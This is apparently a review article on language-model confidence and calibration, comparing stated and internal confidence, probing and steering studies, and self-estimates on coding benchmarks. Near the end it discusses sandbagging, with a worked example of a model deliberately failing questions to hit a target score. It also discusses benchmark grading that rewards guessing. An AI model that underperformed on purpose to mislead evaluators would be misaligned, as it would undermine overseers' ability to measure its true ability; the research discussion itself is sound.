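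A difference like this could arise even if stated confidence reflected only evidence about correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, for example, its confidence predicts the decision perfectly but predicts correctness only as well as the evidence allows. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, since these were the best available measure of the evidence in ordinary models. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, so it was not just noise. But its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because the probability of a single answer token captures little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

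A model's readiness to commit to an answer seems to exist before anyone asks about it. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained probes on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it. The probes predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations toward the pattern typical of low stated confidence made the model withhold more answers, so the link is at least partly causal.

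Stated confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so I would not dismiss it. But two judgments of the same answer by the same model will naturally agree with each other more than with the facts, and the same may well be true of people. A developer who asks an agent for its confidence and also lets it decide when to hand its work to a human therefore has something closer to one safeguard than two.

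### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Part of the explanation may be that training rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it didn't learn in pre-training. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% wrong. A model with no information about someone's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates, but any date it gives will be wrong 364 times out of 365.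 It can avoid the error only by answering "I don't know."

Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but the usual benchmarks discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where an agent that admits it found no fix scores the same as one that submits a broken patch.

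Their remedy is to tell the model in advance how confident it should be before it answers, and to set the penalty accordingly. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25=3$ points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) A model that is 90% sure of an answer can expect $0.9-0.1\times3=0.6$ points and should give it. One that is 60% sure can expect $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ points and should decline. At exactly 75%, the expected score is zero, so it makes no difference whether the model answers or declines.

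Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is certain of 60 answers, all of them right, and has a 30% chance on each of the others. Guessing on those 40 would give it, on average, 12 more right answers and 28 wrong ones. This raises its expected score from 60 to 72 under ordinary grading, but lowers it to $72-84=-12$ with the three-point penalty for each wrong answer.

Real models show the same trade-off. In a comparison OpenAI published in 2025, o4-mini was slightly more accurate on SimpleQA than GPT-5-thinking-mini, which got 22% right (Republic World, 2025). But o4-mini got 75% wrong, far more than the newer model. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini first, but with a one-point penalty per error, it would score minus 50 or worse out of 100.

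*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the argument, concludes that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can avoid hallucinations by abstaining. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that benchmark grading changes how models behave, because the 2025 paper doesn't train a model under each grading rule to see whether its behavior changes. The argument also explains guessing better than overconfidence. Right-or-wrong grading ignores stated confidence, so a model could guess, add that it is only 30% sure, and lose no points, which means something else must push stated confidence up.

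### How post-training changes calibration

Training on human preferences may be one cause of overconfidence. Developers often train a reward model, a second model that scores an assistant's answers roughly as people would, and then train the assistant to get high scores. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that such reward models often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct, so an assistant trained on those scores will learn to sound confident.

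OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives an early sign that post-training can harm calibration, in a comparison that Kalai and colleagues reprint. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the lettered options were well calibrated after pre-training and noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. The comparison covers only one model and concerns its internal confidence.

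Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested whether the harm came from post-training itself or from the chat format, which labels each passage as the user's or the assistant's. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the average ECE of the option probabilities was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.22 for the post-trained models with it. Most of the harm therefore came from post-training, which also made the models about four points more accurate.

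They then asked the models to state a percentage for each of the four options. Expected calibration error averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained models in the chat format. These values are higher than in most studies partly because three of every four options were wrong. Still, they suggest that the stated percentages were poorly calibrated before post-training and that post-training made them worse.

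Models' confidence in an answer also depended on where it appeared in the chat. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer twice, once as their own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The table shows the average increases in confidence and ECE for the six open models and, separately, for GPT-5.2.

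| How they asked | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 | ECE, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +16 points | +0.098 | +8 points | +0.077 |
| Percentage | +18 points | +0.179 | +11 points | +0.087 |
| Phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | +27 points | +0.261 | +22 points | +0.113 |

This suggests an easy correction, which is to paste the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence. The paper's claim that this improves calibration by "up to 26%" refers to the 0.261 in the table, or 26 percentage points of ECE. The improvement varied widely. With phrases, it was 2.5 points for the larger Llama model and 44 for the larger Qwen model. On school math, common misconceptions and open-ended versions of the exam questions, the average improvements ranged from 6 to 18 points.

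Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias". In their interpretation, the model treats having produced an answer as a sign that it must have been sure of it. We would expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, which should raise confidence in the user's answers.

On MMLU, however, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's "own" answer, regardless of which one it would have chosen. This meant that 75% of the answers it rated were wrong, so lowering confidence across the board would tend to improve ECE. The results on school math and open-ended questions show that the bias isn't limited to multiple choice. But the paper reports no AUROC, so it is unclear how much the correction helps a user tell right answers from wrong ones. Finding out whether agents show a similar bias toward their own patches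 would require separate tests on code.

Post-training can harm or improve calibration, and the effect seems to depend on what the training rewards. In Zeng's comparison, reinforcement learning on math or code, which is a form of post-training, improved the calibration of reasoning models' stated confidence on several kinds of reasoning task. Some researchers now reward calibration directly.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in recent models

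Current models know many more obscure facts than the models Zeng and colleagues tested. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, says the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from SimpleQA. Like the rising pass rates on SWE-bench Pro, this greater knowledge should by itself reduce measured overconfidence.

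Whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know is a separate matter, and newer models aren't always better at it. In the tests described in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, that model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to outside sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, about half of the additional answers were wrong.

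OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern in 2025. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* puts o3's hallucination rate at 33%, twice that of the earlier o1. o3 was also more accurate than o1, because it made more claims, both correct and incorrect. Later models did better on tests that resemble ordinary use. According to AIgazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reported that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses contained a major error. Error rates alone can't show whether a model improved by knowing more or by declining to answer more often.

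The evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is harder to interpret. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain its evaluations. OpenAI's announcement also gives the best score across all effort settings, which may overstate performance at the setting a user chooses.

An outside benchmark, AA-Omniscience, covers Google's models. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so a model can lower its rate by declining to answer. The website Live in the Future gives spring 2026 rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 86% for GPT-5.5. All three now have successors, but such a wide spread among leading models of the same period suggests that how often a model guesses depends a good deal on how its developer trains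 it.

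## The case that the knowledge is inside but lost in the report

What a model says may be a poor guide to its errors, either because it has no good information about them or because it has the information and fails to express it. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue for the second explanation and call the problem "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". If they are right, developers could correct a model's stated confidence without teaching the model anything new. The evidence comes mostly from experiments in which researchers read a network's activations and then change them to see what happens.

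### When a model works out its confidence

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model made by their employer, Google DeepMind. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence in each answer by choosing a phrase from a scale, without reasoning in between. These ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they carried some information about correctness for the researchers to trace.

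Two main hypotheses could explain where the model's confidence rating comes from. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model estimates its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer. Under the cached hypothesis, it forms an estimate automatically while answering, stores it and retrieves it when asked.

The order of the text makes it possible to tell these apart. A model processes text in a stack of layers, about sixty in Gemma's case. At each layer, every token has its own activations, and a mechanism called attention lets it draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The prompt contained the question and answer, then a line break, the request for a rating and a colon, after which the model wrote the rating. The line break is also a token, and its activations can't reflect the request, which comes later. Any confidence stored there must therefore have formed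 before the model was asked for a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues first tried steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations, as Lindsey did with the word "dust". They used the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

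The researchers then used patching to test whether one token holds enough information to produce the rating. On questions where Gemma was confident, they replaced the activations of the answer with an average over other answers, which removed the information about what the model had said. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at only the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence, even though the answer's activations were still replaced. In the reverse test, overwriting only the line break partly disrupted the ratings.

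The researchers tested whether the line break held a confidence or only the content of the answer, from which later layers could work out a confidence. They moved the line break's activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the confidence on a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised confidence on the low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect, so the line break carried confidence in addition to any content.

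Finally, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit. When the colon couldn't attend to the question or answer, about 10% of the ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When it couldn't attend to the line break, about 21% changed. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer had a similar effect, but at earlier layers. Confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

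These tests are good evidence for the cached hypothesis, but the blocking left most ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link between the colon and the line break made no difference, probably because the information could travel through the 100-plus tokens between them. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe caching as the dominant route but not the only one. They found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and, with some differences, in Magistral Small, which reasons before it answers.

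### What the stored estimate contains

The stored estimate is more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering and patching the token just before the answer, where the model selects its first word, had no effect on the rating. So the rating seems to reflect an assessment of the finished answer, not just the probabilities of its tokens. Such an assessment could in principle detect an error that the model has already made.

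But these percentages describe what determines the rating, not whether the answer is right. The average token probability predicted correctness slightly better than the rating did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71). The extra information in the stored estimate could include anything that makes the model sound surer, such as a familiar name.

The result is also weaker evidence than it first appears that knowledge is lost in the report. Gemma had a working mechanism for turning a stored estimate into a stated one, but if the stored estimate is wrong from the start, an accurate report of it will be wrong too.

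### A circuit that raises confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a language model that raise its stated confidence. Two small assistant models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the model appeared to have given the right one. Oddly, this often lowered its confidence. For the cases with a sharp drop, they traced which components caused the difference.

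The researchers found a circuit, a small set of connected components that produces a particular behavior. In the Qwen model, 3,000 of the 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them eliminated 75 to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and eight of the top ten were the same on all three sets of questions.

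The researchers then weakened the ten most important components while the model was rating its answers. The table shows the ECE before this steering and at the steering strength that worked best.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B before | Qwen2.5-3B after | Llama-3.2-3B before | Llama-3.2-3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| NQOpen (Google searches) | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.507 | 0.088 |
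| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.074 |

A larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, improved just as much on PopQA, from 0.647 to 0.068.

These are large improvements, but they don't show that the models had hidden knowledge of their errors. Zhao and colleagues conclude that "the model is confident in what it said, not in what is true." One of the questions asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model wrongly said "architect". In such cases, substituting the correct answer ("politician") lowered the model's confidence, but so did substituting a plausible wrong one ("priest"). On average, correct answers reduced the preference for high numbers by 8.5 units, plausible wrong answers by 7.7, and unrelated answers, such as "board game", by 8.7. All the substitutes appeared as the model's own earlier reply, so ownership bias can't explain the drop.

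The circuit explains a good deal about why the model's confidence ratings are high, but turning it down doesn't give the model a better idea of which answers are wrong. For the Llama model on PopQA, increasing the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Better calibration alone should lower the Brier score, so the stronger steering probably made the ratings less informative about which answers were right. Platt scaling, an ordinary rescaling method that fits a curve to past ratings and outcomes, also reached a lower ECE than the circuit interventions in all four comparisons the paper reports.

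### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar looked for the missing knowledge directly, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question fifty times and recorded its success rate on each one. Then they trained a probe to predict that rate from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rates, although the prompt contained nothing about confidence.

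A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state if asked. Each probe gives every activation a weight, and the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two probes it stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the activations could move a long way in the direction that predicts success without changing the stated confidence.

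A near-right angle between the accuracy and confidence directions is weak evidence that the two are separate, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar therefore found ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 for random sets. The confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its predictive power after they removed all ten accuracy directions, and the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96% after they removed the confidence directions. The two kinds of information seem to be largely separate, at least in models of this size.

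Miao and Ungar also found that the relationship between the directions for confidence and accuracy changed with the prompt. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the two were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a confidence and a solution, they were opposed, with a value as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem interferes with judging it. But their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so there was no written reasoning to interfere. The reversal is more likely an effect of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models became better calibrated as they reasoned.

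Miao and Ungar also used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, the probe predicted the success rate, and the researchers steered the model until it stated about that number. On math problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama 3.1, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5. (That is a reduction of between three and eleven times, not the four to seven times that the paper gives.)

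The correction works, but the model only repeats knowledge that the probe supplies. The researchers trained the probe on questions with known outcomes, and nothing suggests that the model would have found the same pattern by itself. Like P(IK), the probe also takes only the question as input, so it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one and may mostly measure general difficulty.

### How loosely the two confidences agree

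If stated confidence reflected internal confidence well, the two should at least rise and fall together. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on thirty open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, they compared each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the probability it gave to the answer it chose. The correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135, so one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other.

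The correlation was much higher, at 0.48, when Zhang and colleagues averaged internal and stated confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt. Combinations with high internal confidence therefore tend to have high stated confidence too, but this does little to help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

Information is lost partly because the ratings bunch together. Smaller base models often rated nearly every answer 8 or 10, which hides differences in certainty between answers. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel, meaning that it conveys only part of the model's internal confidence. Larger base models used more of the scale, and their ratings followed the internal probabilities more closely. In post-trained models, the internal probabilities were often bunched too, close to 100%. Their stated confidence was also less well calibrated, with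 an average ECE of 0.287 against 0.191 for base models.

Changing the prompt did little to help. Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks placed before the question raised the models' stated confidence but weakened its link to their internal probabilities. Asking the models to report the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference.

Even so, a model's stated confidence carries some information about whether its answer is right. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues sampled sixteen answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

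A low correlation also doesn't show which of the two measures is wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that token probabilities are often miscalibrated. The claim that knowledge is lost in the report holds only if the internal measure predicts which answers are correct better than the reported one does.

### Whether the inside predicts correctness any better

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on 1,000 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. Four models answered every question, and the researchers recorded both the probability each model gave its chosen option and the confidence it stated separately.

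| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of token probability | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.43 |

The correlations use rescaled token probabilities. Token probabilities were better than stated confidence in every model, by 0.10 to 0.20. Rescaling the stated confidence lowered its ECE from 0.16–0.27 to 0.032 or less, but couldn't improve its AUROC. This is good evidence that some information is lost when a model states its confidence.

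The models use their internal confidence to decide whether to answer. When the researchers added a fifth option for declining to answer and steered Gemma from low to high confidence, the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. But confidence was a poor guide to which questions the models would get right. When Gemma attempted only a third of the questions, it got 59.2% of those right, compared with 53.7% when it attempted 93%. GPT-4o, without steering, declined 56.6% of the questions, which raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If it had known exactly which questions it would get wrong, it could have attempted the same number without a mistake.

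Kumaran and colleagues then trained probes on Gemma's activations at the last token before the answer, to test whether the activations held something better than either measure. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in rescaled token probability. Given the activations, neither measure helped much in predicting the other. Both measures therefore appear to reflect only part of a richer internal state, as expected under the third view.

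A probe trained on that richer state to predict whether the answer was right had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the rescaled token probability. The activations were much better at predicting whether Gemma would later decline the question, with an AUROC of 0.77 even after the researchers had accounted for both confidence measures, and before any prompt had mentioned declining. Kumaran's study of commitment found the same pattern in Gemma 4.

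The 0.59 figure comes from one model, on questions that were hard for it, so it isn't an upper limit on what models know. The probe also used activations from before the answer, whereas the stored estimate in the trivia experiments appeared just after it. Miao and Ungar's probe did much better on another model and other questions. Still, the finding shows that a rich internal representation of confidence can contain little information about the truth.

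### Same answers, opposite conclusions

All these comparisons assume that a model has one token probability for each answer, but that probability depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* measures how much this matters in twenty combinations of five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. For each combination, the researchers kept the answers, the stated confidence and the grading fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability.

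| Text before the answer | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" in the model's reply | 0.549 | 0.702 |
| The prompt that originally produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.702 |

A researcher who used either of the first two versions would conclude that stated confidence is clearly better, while one who used the third would conclude that the model's internal confidence is better and that information is lost when the model states it. From the first version to the third, the AUROC gap between the two measures shifted by 0.189 on average, more than its average size of 0.145 in the first version. The ECE gap shifted by 0.287, slightly less than its original 0.304. Under each metric, the better measure clearly changed in eight of the twenty combinations.

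Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, was enough to put token probability slightly ahead. This is probably because a chat assistant normally answers a plain question with a full sentence, so the single word "Paris" is an unlikely reply however well the model knows the capital of France. The average token score was 0.149 in the first version and 0.732 in the third.

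When a model judges its own answer, the prompt that produced the answer seems the right place to measure, as the paper recommends. This choice favors the third view, but only by about 0.055 in AUROC. It also matters less on multiple-choice questions, where AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average and which measure did better never changed. The results from Zhang's classification tasks and the SimpleQA test are therefore probably safer than those from studies that use open questions.

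In another experiment in the paper, the researchers gave each model a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, and asked for its confidence in each. The correct answer scored only 5.6 points higher on average. It scored higher in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and lower in 22%. If ties count as half, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. This suggests that stated confidence reached its AUROC of 0.702 across different questions largely by separating easy questions from hard ones. That fits Zhao's finding that the confidence circuit hardly distinguishes a correct substitute from a plausible wrong one.

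### What "the model knows" can mean

Whether these models know when they are wrong depends on what counts as knowledge. If a model knows whatever a trained probe can find in its activations, Miao and Ungar's models know a good deal about which questions they will get right. This is a weak standard, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. In the trivia experiments, probes could detect confidence and correctness even at tokens where steering had no effect on Gemma's output.

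We could also require the signal to affect what the model does. The steering experiments meet this condition, since changing the signal changes both the model's stated confidence and its decision to answer. But the signal they identify is one of confidence, and on hard questions it was only loosely related to whether the model was right.

Token probability was a better guide than stated confidence to which answers to check. On trivia and similar questions, its AUROC was about 0.05 higher when researchers measured token probability in the prompt that produced the answer. On the hard multiple-choice questions, it was 0.10 to 0.20 higher. The third view is right that the report loses information, but the best of these token-probability AUROCs were still only about 0.75, so a wrong answer would outrank a right one about a quarter of the time. Training a model to state its internal confidence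 faithfully would not fix these ranking errors unless its activations also hold information about correctness that its token probabilities lack.

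## Whether self-knowledge holds up when the task is a code change

A patch is harder to judge than a trivia answer because it can fail on account of code the model never read, and the model doesn't see the tests that decide the outcome. Barkan and colleagues (December 2025) and Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) asked models to estimate their chances of success on such tasks. Both found that the estimates were much too high and at best moderately good at separating successes from failures.

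### Predicting success before writing any code

Barkan and colleagues began with short tasks, the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench. They showed each problem to models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and asked each model how likely it was to solve the problem in one attempt. They warned the model in the prompt that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing would then be a very serious mistake. In a separate conversation, each model wrote the code, and the researchers ran the problem's tests on it.

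Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Among the Llama and GPT models, those with greater general ability were not clearly better in either respect. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability and ranking, measured by AUROC, seemed to improve, but most still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. Some of the fall in overconfidence may reflect the more capable models' higher success rates.

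The models had to reply with a bare percentage and no reasoning, so this experiment measured something like a first impression.

### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

An inflated estimate does harm when somebody acts on it, so in the second experiment the model had to decide whether to accept coding contracts. It received nine BigCodeBench tasks, one at a time, and for each it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct submission earned \$1, an incorrect one cost \$1, and declining cost nothing. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation. The instructions also described failing an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence.

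Barkan and colleagues fixed the odds at one half. They took 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, then built one sequence for each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks. (They adjusted the tasks slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the solvable contracts and a share $a_u$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

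$$E[\text{profit}] = \tfrac12\,(a_s - a_u)$$

A model that accepts or declines every contract earns nothing on average. A model that accepts all the contracts it can solve and no others averages 50 cents per contract. One that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 50% of the others averages 15 cents.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, was accepting about half of them, the ideal share, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets. Yet every model kept predicting success on more than half of the contracts.

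Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, so it was no better at judging code. The model earned more because, after failing, it began to decline the contracts it rated lowest, which had been less likely to succeed from the start.

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions followed from the estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. Such thresholds predicted nearly all the decisions of every model. They then used the thresholds to work out how much the model valued each dollar. At a threshold of $p$, a model with profit $w$ is indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function $u$ must satisfy

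$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A model that maximized expected profit would have a threshold of 50%. Suppose instead that the threshold is 75% when profit is zero. Setting the utilities $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $0.75 + 0.25\,u(-1) = 0$, so $u(-1) = -3$, and a lost dollar counts three times as much as a gained one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

The study's central finding is that the models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their own ability, but those estimates were too high. On this account, a model takes on work it can't do because it overestimates its ability.

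That conclusion is a little stronger than the test supports. For any threshold strictly between 0 and 100%, the equation produces a utility function that rises with profit, so the models could hardly have failed that part. The consistent threshold is a real result, but the models gave the estimate and the decision in the same line of text, which makes agreement easy. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows a model's readiness to commit suggests that the estimate and the decision may have a common source.

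Risk aversion also hid some of the overconfidence. The instructions were to maximize profit, which means accepting any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. Sonnet 3.5 accepted the right number of contracts because its high threshold offset its high estimates, but the two errors might not cancel with different stakes. The choice of tasks also helped the models. They had all solved and failed the same ones, so a model could do well by judging general difficulty, without knowing its own particular weaknesses.

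Barkan and colleagues find these results somewhat reassuring for AI safety, because overconfidence makes it harder for a model to sandbag, or deliberately score below its true ability on a test. To hit a target score, the model must know which questions it would otherwise get right. Suppose it expects to pass 90 of 100 questions, would really pass 60, and aims for 50. If it deliberately fails 40 of the 90 it expects to pass, chosen at random, it ends up with about 33, which evaluators might well notice. But Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly in later models.

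### Judging the finished patch

Kaddour and colleagues used harder tasks, 100 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Pro. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the patches, and separate runs of the same model estimated the chance that each patch would pass. For the estimate made beforehand, a run could read the code and its history but couldn't change or execute anything. For the estimate made afterward, it saw the patch and could explore the patched code, but again couldn't run the tests.

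| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate in advance | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the fact | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC in advance | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the fact | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Brier score in advance | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score after the fact | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
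| Brier score from always stating the pass rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last row, which follows from the pass rates, serves as a baseline. Someone who knew only how often each model succeeded would have forecast better than the model did after reading the patch.

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for passing patches were below 30%.

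The AUROC values are much less certain than the averages, because each model produced only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made before the task, and 0.42 to 0.67 for those Opus 4.5 made afterward. The data are consistent with anything from no discrimination to a moderately useful signal.

All three models ranked the tasks by likely success slightly more accurately before seeing a patch than after. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. The run made in advance estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the fix depended on the exact name of a Chromium setting, which it couldn't look up. The run that reviewed the patch found the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what made the task difficult.

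This explanation is reasonable, but the effect it explains may not exist, because none of the three differences is statistically significant. If there were no real effect, all three would still favor the in-advance estimates one time in eight by chance, and more often if the models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Faulty tests may exaggerate the overconfidence, but they can't explain all of it. OpenAI later estimated in an audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and each had wrongly failed a correct patch, the true success rates would be 65%, 52% and 57%. These are all still below the after-the-fact estimates, though for Opus 4.5 the gap would shrink to four points. Wrong verdicts also tend to push AUROC toward 0.5, so the models may distinguish their successes from their failures somewhat better than the table suggests.

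### Estimates made while the agent works

As an agent works, it finds the relevant files, runs commands and sees errors, so one would expect its estimates to improve. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked the model for an estimate after every tool call (a single action such as running a command) and again after it submitted its patch. They used 499 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with up to 70 tool calls each. They told the model that the accuracy of its estimates mattered more than solving the task.

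The experiment covered five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less so. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call for only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning).

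The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so AUROC improved at first. Later, their confidence on the failed tasks caught up, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models did significantly better when asked to reflect on the patch they had submitted.

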